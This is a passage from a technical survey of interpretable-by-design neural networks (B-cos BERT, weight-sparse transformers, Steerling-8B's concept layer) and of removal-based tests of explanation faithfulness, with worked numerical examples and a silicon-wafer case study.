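Another design uses two networks. A selector marks some of the words, and a predictor then sees only those. Training typically minimises

error on the label + λ · number of words kept

A large λ forces short selections, which lowers accuracy when the evidence is scattered through a long text. With λ = 0, the selector can keep everything, and the model is no more constrained than an ordinary one. So the accuracy lost with this design depends on how short the explanation has to be.

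These models are also difficult to train. The selector either keeps or drops each word, so a slight change to it usually leaves the selection the same, which gives the training algorithm no signal about whether the change helped. Wang and colleagues note that such difficulties may limit the models' use on real tasks.

In return, users get a guarantee that attention doesn't offer, since the predictor can't use a word it never received. But the selector has read the whole text, and its choice of words can leak information about the ones it removes. Suppose it keeps only "cells" from "no malignant cells", but keeps "malignant cells" in reports of cancer. The predictor could learn that "cells" alone means benign. It would be accurate, and the displayed word would be the only one it saw, but the reason for the diagnosis would be the deleted "no". Wang and colleagues make the related criticism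 that both parts are neural networks, so users can't see why the selector chose the words or how the predictor used them.

### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues' own design adapts the B-cos networks used on images. An ordinary network computes W(x)x + b(x), where b(x) collects the constants from all its layers. Because b(x) belongs to no particular word, a list of word contributions leaves part of the score unexplained. Wang and colleagues replace the linear layers with B-cos layers using B = 1.5. They also remove the constants and a function near the output, so the word contributions add up exactly to the score of the predicted class.

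They start from BERT's existing weights and convert the model while fine-tuning it for the task. This partly answers the objection that designers of interpretable models are always catching up with new black boxes, although it requires access to the black box's weights.

The converted BERT was about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary BERT on AG News and HateXplain, and 4.21 points less accurate on IMDB. IMDB's film reviews are long and often mix praise with complaints, which may make them harder for the constrained model.

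The next table shows how far the predicted probability fell in the masking test, in points:

| Explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, ordinary BERT | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos explanation, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful than post-hoc ones. The table supports this, but comparing explanations of two different models exaggerates the advantage on two of the tasks. The converted model's output changes more when important words are removed, so post-hoc methods also score higher on it. When both methods explain the same model, the B-cos explanation leads by 6.2 points on AG News and 5.3 on IMDB, compared with 12.1 and 17.0 when they explain different models.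 Its lead on HateXplain is nearly 15 points in both comparisons.

In the test with joined passages, B-cos explanations scored highest on AG News and HateXplain, but on IMDB they scored 70.3%, compared with 71.3% for a sampling method applied to ordinary BERT. Someone classifying film reviews would give up about four points of accuracy for an explanation that is much better by the other measure but no better on this test. For the other two tasks, the trade looks worthwhile.

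### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers constrained transformers by training them with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each unit is connected to only a few others. Researchers can then look for a *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that still does a simple task, such as closing a bracket in computer code.

The paper compares sparse and dense models with similar pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. A task that takes 1,600 connections in a dense model might take 100 in a sparse one, few enough for a person to trace with patience. Deleting only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient, which is good evidence that they describe what the model uses.

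A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The circuit comparison matches models by loss, so it can't show how much sparsity hurts performance. A network whose weights are mostly zero has fewer connections, so it would probably need more units to reach the same loss. The follow-up reports only that such models keep "some language modeling capability". The results also concern simple behaviours, and the circuit for summarising a medical history may be too large to read.

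The OpenAI paper also describes a way to apply sparse models to an existing dense one. The method trains a sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the two models' internal numbers, so that a mixture of layers from both still predicts text well. If this works on large models, the sparse model could serve as an explanation of a black box, and would need the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation.

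### Concept bottlenecks for text

Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to score each text for a list of concepts, and then fit a linear predictor to the scores. The predictor is easy to interpret, but the scores come from a black box. The method is also expensive. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), it needs several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited its use to 250 texts per dataset.

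That paper's own model, CB-LLM, puts the concept layer inside a language model. It handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts without using GPT-4 to label the concepts, and it can generate text as well as classify it. *Concept Layers* (2025) argues that CB-LLM relies on another language model to propose the concepts, and that each version works for only one task.

As with images, matching an ordinary classifier's accuracy would not show that the concepts' names are right.

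### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Steerling-8B is a much larger attempt, trained by Guide Labs on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It generates text by filling in masked positions in blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models generate text strictly from left to right.

Just before the output, the concept layer splits the backbone's list of numbers h into three parts and adds them up again:

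h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from about 33,000 *known* concepts. Each has a score between 0 and 1 and its own list of numbers, and k̂ is the sum of the lists multiplied by the scores. The second part, û, is built in the same way from about 100,000 *unknown* concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The *residual* ε is whatever remains. The output layer then gives each possible word y a score of

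k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that word. If a concept such as "negative test result" would add 2.0 to the word "benign" at full strength, and its score is 0.9, it contributes 1.8. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at once, so a person could in principle read the whole list.

The names come from a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and Atlas grouped the tags into concepts. A second model then labelled the training text with these concepts. Training penalised Steerling-8B for wrong concept scores and for overlap between the known and unknown parts.

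Madsen and colleagues require five things of an interpretable model:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit, within a stated tolerance |
| Validity | The model has seen edits of that kind in training |
| Interpretation | Each concept's name describes what its variable encodes |
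| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest |

The concept layer exactly meets the agreement condition for one kind of edit, lowering a concept's score while holding the rest of the sum fixed. The output then changes by the amount listed.

The model's word-level explanations are less well supported. They use Integrated Gradients, which tracks how the model's output changes as each word gradually replaces a mask. Madsen and colleagues say that the model was trained on the states along this path. But each position in a training input holds either a word or a mask, never a blend such as 40% of one and 60% of the other, so the intermediate states don't clearly meet the paper's own validity condition. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers Integrated Gradients.

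### Names and coverage

Guide Labs asked human raters to judge how well various names fitted the words typical of a concept, without telling them where the names came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This shows that the Atlas names make sense for groups of words in the training text, but not that Steerling-8B's variables encode the same things, because Atlas produces the names before the model exists.

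As a separate measure of the variables, another language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes most strongly fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which is fairly good, but this measure would not detect leakage.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the output scores, leaving 12.4% for the residual. This figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts named before training. It also ignores signs. If the known part contributes +5, the unknown part −4 and the residual +1, the total score is 2. The concepts' share is (5 + 4)/(5 + 4 + 1), or 90%, even though removing the residual would halve the score.

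### Whether the concepts cause the output

A short pseudonymous forum post about the model's release, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The post doesn't test this claim, but the model's equations support a version of it.

Madsen and colleagues define the residual as ε = h − k̂ − û. Substituting this into the sum gives

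h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The concept layer therefore passes on exactly the numbers it received, as the paper notes. Suppose "benign" has a score of 5, of which the layer assigns 2 to "negative test result", 2 to unknown concepts and 1 to the residual. If the layer had wrongly assigned 0 to the negative result, the residual would have been 3 and the score would still have been 5. The concept scores affect the output only if someone edits one without recalculating the residual, or removes the residual.

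Guide Labs sometimes deleted the residual at random during training, which pushed the model to put useful information into the concepts. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's release post, reports that removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. A user who wants the concept scores to determine the output could therefore run the model without a residual. But much of the prediction might still come from unknown concepts.

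*Steering*, which pushes the model towards a concept while it generates text, expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced lower-quality text. Guide Labs added a concept's list of numbers to the model's internal numbers and had another language model rate the text from 0 to 2, separately for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering also worked poorly on less common concepts, roughly a third of which never became active at any strength Guide Labs tried.

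Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen such edits in training. When they trained it to respond to the edits, the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. So training can make the concepts influence what the model writes, but the labels and the concept layer weren't enough to make this reliable.

### The scaling study

To measure what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were ordinary models that write from left to right, with and without the layer, and two were models of Steerling-8B's type, again with and without it. They trained several sizes of each at four computing budgets, found the lowest loss for each budget, and fitted the curve

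loss = a · C^α

where C is the amount of computation and α is negative, because loss falls as computation increases.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Steerling-8B's type | −0.053 | −0.072 |

For the left-to-right models, ten times more computation multiplies the loss by about 0.87 without the concept layer and 0.85 with it. Madsen and colleagues describe the layer's effect as a small, fixed shift in the exponents behind these factors for each type of model, not a penalty that grows with computation.

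Models with concepts improve faster in these curves, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that they would eventually overtake the others. They point out that the concept list stays the same size, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the curve steeper. The same effect could hide a modest penalty that grows with size. The study is good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, but it doesn't measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

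The paper compares the loss of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with forecasts based on smaller concept models. Its loss was 2.72, while the better of two fitted curves predicted 2.61 and the simpler one predicted 2.25. This shows that the better curve extrapolates fairly well. Measuring how much interpretability affects the loss would require an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without a concept layer.

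The comparison also doesn't measure any accuracy lost through masked training, because both models in each pair were trained the same way. Guide Labs chose this method partly because it makes deleting a word a fair test. The comparison leaves out a problem during training as well. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak when the training schedule began masking most of the text. It recovered after Guide Labs changed the schedule and the data.

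Reports differ on how much accuracy a model loses under a stricter constraint, where it has no residual that lets it bypass its concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that an earlier Guide Labs design with no residual stayed close to ordinary models in accuracy. The 2026 paper found a larger loss. In a smaller version of Steerling, removing the residual throughout training lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best of four endings to a passage, from about 36% to 31%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual, so the small loss in the scaling study described earlier was measured under the looser constraint.

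### Steerling-8B and other language models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times more computation. The table gives average scores in percent, over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions. The two sets of tests differ, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
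|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

According to the paper, the base version of Steerling-8B is within about 10% of its peers on average. It scores 6.2 points, or 11%, below their mean of 57.8, and almost 16 points below OLMo 2, the best of them. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what most people would use, scores 11.8 points, or 26%, below its peers' mean of 45.4.

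These gaps don't isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy either, because the other models used more computation and different data, which could account for some or all of Steerling-8B's deficit. The concept layer may reduce accuracy even though Steerling-8B outperforms LLaMA2, since LLaMA2 dates from 2023 and developers have improved their data and methods since then.

Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B to users through its product Clarity, so it has an interest in good results. It measured Steerling-8B's scores itself and took the other models' scores from published reports and a public leaderboard. It has released the base model's weights, so outsiders can check the most important claims. A useful first test would be to remove the residual and the unknown concepts separately and measure how much accuracy the named concepts support by themselves.

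All the models in the table are small by current standards and far less capable than the strongest systems now available. No interpretable-by-design language model described here has been shown to match those systems. Madsen and colleagues forecast from their scaling curves that a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible. Gao and colleagues still call the field "emerging".

How much the accuracy gap matters depends on the task. A hospital that sorts pathology reports into a few categories may find a B-cos version of BERT accurate enough, or even a word-count model if the reports use standard wording. If it wants a system to read a patient's full history and answer doctors' questions, the available interpretable models are much weaker than the best black boxes, and the hospital would need strong evidence about the explanations to justify the loss in accuracy.

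## Testing an explanation by removing what it marks as important

A hospital that keeps a black box for its accuracy needs to check whether the model's explanations are true. The most common test deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and measures how the output changes. If a heat map marks a patch of tissue as the reason for a high cancer score, blanking the patch should lower the score. The audit of bird classifiers similarly blurred wings and heads to check concept scores, but most removal tests check attributions.

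### Computing an attribution

Attribution methods get their scores either from a network's gradients or from its responses to altered inputs. Grad-CAM, which is popular for images, uses gradients. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, give its formulas. A late layer of an image network produces several feature maps, each a small grid with one number for each region of the image. Grad-CAM gives each map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, the average rate at which the class score rises as the map's numbers rise. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

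heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose two maps have weights of 2 and −1. A region where they have values of 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5, while a region where they have values of 1 and 4 gets 0.

RISE doesn't look inside the network. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the probability of the class each time:

S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ

Here Mᵢ is a mask with ones where the image stays visible and zeros where it doesn't, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the partly hidden image, and f is the probability. A region scores highly if the probability stays high when the region is visible. Suppose there are four masks. A region visible in two of them, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, scores (0.9 + 0.8)/4, or 0.425. Another region, visible in two masks with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, scores 0.225. Jia and colleagues use 4,000 masks, so explaining one image takes 4,000 runs of the network.

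Grad-CAM and RISE can produce different maps for the same image and network, and both maps may look sensible.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For images, the deletion test removes pixels in the order in which the heat map ranks them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which credits the test to Petsiuk and colleagues, defines the score after k pixels as

Deletion(k) = f(x with its k highest-ranked pixels set to x₀)

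where x₀ is a fill value such as black. Plotting this for every k gives the deletion curve, and the area under the curve is the deletion score. A low score is good, because it means that the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. Papers call both areas "AUC", but the curves have nothing to do with the AUC that compares Mirai with AsymMirai.

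For example, suppose the probability is 0.9 for the whole image and then 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. The deletion score is about 0.24. With a worse ranking, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, for a score of about 0.59. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number.

For text, researchers usually report two differences. If r is the set of words that the explanation marks,

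comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

DeYoung and colleagues codified both measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the marked words. A *low* sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the marked words were nearly enough to produce the prediction by themselves. Both scores depend on how many words are marked, so *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models, computes them for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

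In an invented example, a classifier scores a film review as 0.90 negative, and the explanation marks only the word "dreadful" as important. Without that word the review scores 0.40, and the word alone scores 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which look like excellent results.

Now suppose that blanking any random word in the review lowers the score by 0.45. The explanation beats chance by only 0.05.

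### Inputs that the model has never seen

Replacing "the" with a blank removes almost no information about whether a review is negative, so if the score still falls by 0.45, the network is reacting to the blank itself. The network learned from complete reviews, so a review with a blank is an *out-of-distribution input*, and training didn't determine how the network should respond to it. When deleting "dreadful" lowers the score by 0.50, the blank might account for 0.45 of the fall and the missing evidence for 0.05.

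Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found this problem in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They replaced every word of the test texts with a mask. With only the length of the text to go on, a classifier should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse, even though masks are part of RoBERTa's pretraining. The masking test that favoured B-cos explanations of text masked up to 90% of the words, so this finding casts some doubt on that test too, unless the fine-tuning of those models included heavily masked texts.

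Comparing an explanation with random deletion takes little computation, and a removal score is hard to interpret without that comparison. But it fully corrects the problem only if random and marked deletions disturb the network equally, and on images they often won't. The top 10% of a heat map's pixels may form a solid blob, while a random 10% look like static, and a network can react very differently to the two when they are blacked out. For text, sufficiency is probably the more fragile measure, because one word on its own resembles a normal review much less than a review with one word missing does.

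### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which ranks the pixels of every image by importance, replaces the highest-ranked share with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with blanks, a loss of accuracy should reflect missing information. On artificial data with the informative features ranked last, accuracy didn't fall until the other 75% of features had been removed.

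The method requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of attribution method and removal level, so comparing six methods at five levels would take 150 training runs.

The results can also be hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to the photographs in CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients and two other methods, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The methods may have marked the wrong pixels, or the remaining 30% may have contained enough information for a new network to learn the task another way. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

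ROAR's main weakness as a test of faithfulness is that the retrained network can learn to use other features. A faithful explanation of the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" marks that word, and ROAR deletes it from every image. The new network then learns to use the lungs instead, accuracy barely changes, and the faithful explanation gets a bad score. A hospital needs to know about the model it is using, but, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about the particular model.

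According to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, a retrained network can also learn to infer the answer from which regions were removed. Suppose an attribution method tends to mark the upper lung in patients with tuberculosis and the lower lung in patients with pneumonia. Once those regions are blank, the new network can diagnose the patient from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the explanation again looks worse than it is.

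Removal tests also unfairly favour smooth heat maps. In the CIFAR-10 study, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. When the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps, it performed similarly to the other two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a later variant, ROAD. One likely reason is that a network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole. A blurrier map removes larger patches, so it destroys more information even if it is no more faithful to the original model.

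### Filling the gap

Another remedy keeps the original network and replaces the deleted part with realistic content. *GANMEX* produces this content with a generative network, which creates artificial images. In the paper's own ROAR comparison, attributions that used these replacements outperformed those that used zeros.

A realistic replacement for removed content may itself be evidence. Suppose "no" is removed from "no malignant cells" in a pathology report, and a language model fills the gap. Most reports are benign, so the model will usually put "no" back. The classifier's score won't change, and the word will appear not to matter, although it determines the diagnosis. If the model fills in "many", the test measures the effect of turning a benign report into a malignant one. That effect is legitimate to measure, but it differs from the effect of leaving the information out.

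No way of removing a feature is neutral. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) therefore trains and evaluates its explanations under several definitions of a missing feature. An explanation that does well under all of them is more credible, but one that does well under only some could still be accurate for the kinds of removal its user cares about.

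### Training the model on masked inputs

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar change the model instead of the test. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch of texts complete. In each of the other texts, they mask a random share of the words, between 0% and 100%. The classifier has therefore been trained on texts with anything from a few words missing to nearly all of them. It is still an ordinary RoBERTa, with no restriction on what it computes.

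They tried this on 16 classification datasets, with five training runs for each model. They report that performance on complete texts was no worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, and that it improved on some tasks. They show this comparison in charts instead of paired numbers. A separate table lists the smaller model's accuracy as 94% on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 80% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table doesn't show which kind of fine-tuning produced these results.

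The claim of no loss needs a qualification, because the average across datasets leaves out failed runs. On two artificial question-answering tasks, training the larger model with masks was unstable, and up to three of five runs failed. Madsen and colleagues blame the default training settings, which were not designed for those tasks, and expect that tuning would help. Masked training also took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Even so, it compares well with the B-cos version of BERT, which has built-in explanations but lost between one and four points of accuracy.

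Madsen and colleagues then checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the model. For each of the model's activations, they recorded the range of values that masked validation texts produced. They used these ranges to estimate how unusual a new masked text's values were, and combined the estimates into one statistical test. Only the models trained on masks passed consistently. They acknowledge that the test can reveal unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar. The test also flagged fully masked texts on a few datasets, which they attribute to the small number of such texts in the reference set.

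To score an explanation, they mask the 10% of words it ranks highest, explain the partly masked text afresh, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left. Recomputing the explanation matters when a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", because "boring" may become important only after "dreadful" has gone. The score is the area between this accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. In effect, it is the average number of percentage points by which accuracy falls below the random control. Here are some results for the smaller model, on SST2 and on bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task:

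| Explanation | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input × gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records the change in the output. A signed explanation separates words that support the label from words that count against it, while an unsigned one ranks both kinds together by the size of their effect. If a classifier labels "a dull film with a wonderful ending" positive, an unsigned explanation might rank "dull" highly, even though masking it would make the classifier more confident.

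Madsen and colleagues conclude that explanations based on masking are consistently the most faithful. Their SST2 results clearly support this, but on bAbI-2 signed Integrated Gradients does as well as signed leave-one-out. On SST2, keeping the sign raises leave-one-out's score by 35 points, more than its 20-point lead over signed Integrated Gradients. Multiplying the input by the gradient did worse on SST2 than choosing words at random.

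Beam search scores highest partly because it optimises the score. It tries many orders of masking and keeps the ones that damage the prediction most. The order it finds does describe the effect of masking for this model and this kind of edit. But such a search could also find odd combinations of gaps that disrupt the model's prediction, and the test would count this as faithfulness. The same concern applies to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, which optimises the insertion and deletion areas for images. Beam search is also slow. It took almost 21 hours on 1,000 bAbI-2 texts, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out and two minutes for the gradient, and it was impractical for long texts such as the medical notes in two of the datasets.

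Masked training provides a fairer test of explanations, but the results don't show that it made the explanations more faithful. Measuring that would require scoring explanations of an ordinary model by masking, a test that Madsen and colleagues consider invalid. A hospital that sorts pathology reports with an unrestricted network could use the fairer test to reject an explanation method that failed. It would have to plan for this before fine-tuning, and it would need the model's weights. The method doesn't immediately extend to models that write text from left to right, although Madsen and colleagues suggest ways to adapt it.

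### Explanations that contain the answer

Methods such as LIME must run the model many times for each input, so researchers sometimes train a selector to mark the important features in a single pass. They train it alongside a predictor that receives only the selected features, as in the text classifiers that predict from a few selected words.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the selector and predictor together allows the selector to encode the prediction in its choice of features. For example, the selector could mark a single pixel on each chest X-ray, in the top left corner if the patient is healthy and in the bottom right if the patient has pneumonia. Neither pixel contains lung tissue, but the predictor can be right every time by learning which corner means which diagnosis, so a single background pixel would count as a perfect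 explanation under the sufficiency test.

Their remedy, EVAL-X, judges the selected features with a predictor trained separately from the selector. This predictor learns to estimate the label from any subset of the input. Its training includes the top left corner of images from both healthy and sick patients, so it learns that the corner is uninformative, and an explanation that selects only the corner scores no better than guessing. A companion method, REAL-X, uses this kind of predictor while training the selector, which removes the reward for encoding the answer. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X had advantages in numerical tests and in an evaluation by radiologists.

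EVAL-X estimates how much the selected features reveal about the true label. This catches encoded answers but doesn't test whether the black box used those features. If the black box relied on the word "portable" on an X-ray, an explanation that marked diseased lung could score well on EVAL-X and still misdescribe the black box. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same network to classify inputs and evaluate explanations.

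### Four networks that inspect silicon wafers

Jia and colleagues' own experiments show how much a removal score depends on how it is calculated. They trained four networks on silicon wafer maps, which mark the defective chips. The collection has 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes, and about 85% of these maps have no defect pattern. They therefore measured classification with macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, so a network can't score well by always answering "none".

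Three of the networks used Grad-CAM. ViT-Tiny, an image transformer, used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all 12 layers to estimate how much each 4-by-4-pixel patch contributes to the position from which the network reads its answer. The table shows macro-F1 and deletion scores; lower deletion scores are better. The first two columns of scores are averages over three training runs, and the others come from one run.

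| Network and its usual explanation | Macro-F1 | Deletion, filled with zeros | Deletion, filled with blur | Deletion using RISE, filled with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |

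The most accurate network has the worst deletion score and the least accurate has the best, but the rest of the table shows that a factory does not have to choose between good predictions and good explanations. With RISE, DenseNet121's deletion score drops to 0.130, which is better than ViT-Tiny's score with its usual method. The poor result came from Grad-CAM, not from the network being hard to explain. Jia and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny and got a deletion score of 0.492, about the same as for a random ranking.

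Deletion scores from different networks aren't directly comparable, because they also depend on each network's confidence. Suppose we delete pixels in random order for two networks, and the first network's probability falls gradually from 0.99 to 0.50 on a blank image, while the second's falls from 0.60 to 0.10. The first will have a deletion score of about 0.75 and the second about 0.35, even though the order was random for both. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar warn against comparing these scores between models without rescaling them.

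In this study, though, different levels of confidence don't explain the gap. Deleting pixels in random order gave 0.508 for DenseNet121, 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.480 for ViT-Tiny. In the same training run, Grad-CAM scored 0.544 on DenseNet121, slightly worse than random deletion, and 0.486 on ResNet18, barely better. Attention Rollout scored 0.221 on ViT-Tiny, far better than random deletion. Weak classification doesn't explain the gap either, since the ranking was the same on 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly.

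On ResNet18, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. A casual user could miss this fault when the maps were displayed over the wafers, because the pattern of chips showed through and made the maps look as if they varied.

The choice of fill matters more. Filling the deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image puts ResNet18 first and ViT-Tiny next to last. Zero is a natural choice for wafers because it already represents the background, while blurring may leave part of a cluster of defects visible. However, all four networks were trained on rotated, flipped and slightly noisy copies of wafers, not partly blanked ones, so the zero-fill scores could partly reflect how each network reacts to unfamiliar holes.

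RISE also has an advantage in a zero-fill test, because it finds important pixels by setting parts of the image to zero. That advantage didn't carry over to a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of object, some of them defective. On that dataset, Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks that use Grad-CAM, scoring 0.413 against RISE's 0.886 on ResNet18. Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score of the four usual methods, at 0.770, even though its maps overlapped most with the real defects and would probably have been the most convincing to an inspector.

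A factory with the wafer data could reasonably keep DenseNet121, which scores about 11 points higher on macro-F1 than ViT-Tiny, and use RISE to examine important decisions. Each RISE map takes 4,000 extra runs of the model. The factory would have to repeat the test for a different product, because neither ranking of the methods held on both datasets.

### Whether removal tests agree

Deletion and insertion often favour different explanations for the same network and images. On the MVTec photographs with ResNet18, Grad-CAM scores better than RISE on deletion, but RISE scores better on insertion, by 0.905 to 0.846. The two tests also disagree for Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny, and agree only for DenseNet121. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two ways of removing pixels because earlier work found the scores sensitive to such choices.

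*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines the same problem for the measures comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*. Like Guide Labs' measure of faithfulness, infidelity is based on the gap between predicted and observed changes, so lower values are better.

A second invented review shows how the measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. It contains "dreadful" and "boring" and scores 0.90 negative. Removing either word lowers the score only to 0.85, because the other remains, but removing both lowers it to 0.30. "Dreadful" alone scores 0.80. An explanation that marks only "dreadful" therefore has a good sufficiency of 0.10 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.05. Attributing 0.05 to each word gives zero infidelity when words are deleted one at a time, but it predicts a fall of 0.10 when both are deleted, and the actual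 fall is 0.60.

Sufficiency measures whether "dreadful" was enough for the network to assign the label, while comprehensiveness measures whether the label depended on that word. A paper that reports only the measure that favours its method and calls the result faithfulness obscures this difference.

Some measures also favour particular methods by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a measure that checks for completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in output from a baseline. Integrated Gradients and SHAP should pass automatically, but the impossibility theorems show that a complete attribution can guarantee little.

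There is some evidence for preferring comprehensiveness and sufficiency on text. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses them because Chan and colleagues compared them with four other measures in 2022 and found that they favoured more faithful explanations and were efficient to compute. Both measures still need a random control and a model trained on text with gaps. With an ordinary classifier, both could indicate that "dreadful" was decisive even if the score had fallen mainly because of the blank.

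## Testing explanation methods where the right answer is known

Different removal tests often rank the same explanations differently, and nobody can settle the disagreement without knowing what the network used. Some researchers therefore build cases in which they know at least part of the answer beforehand. They might erase what a network has learned and check whether the heat map changes, as a faithful one should. They might also train a network to rely on a particular word and check whether the explanation marks that word.

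### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers to check whether its heat maps changed. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step.

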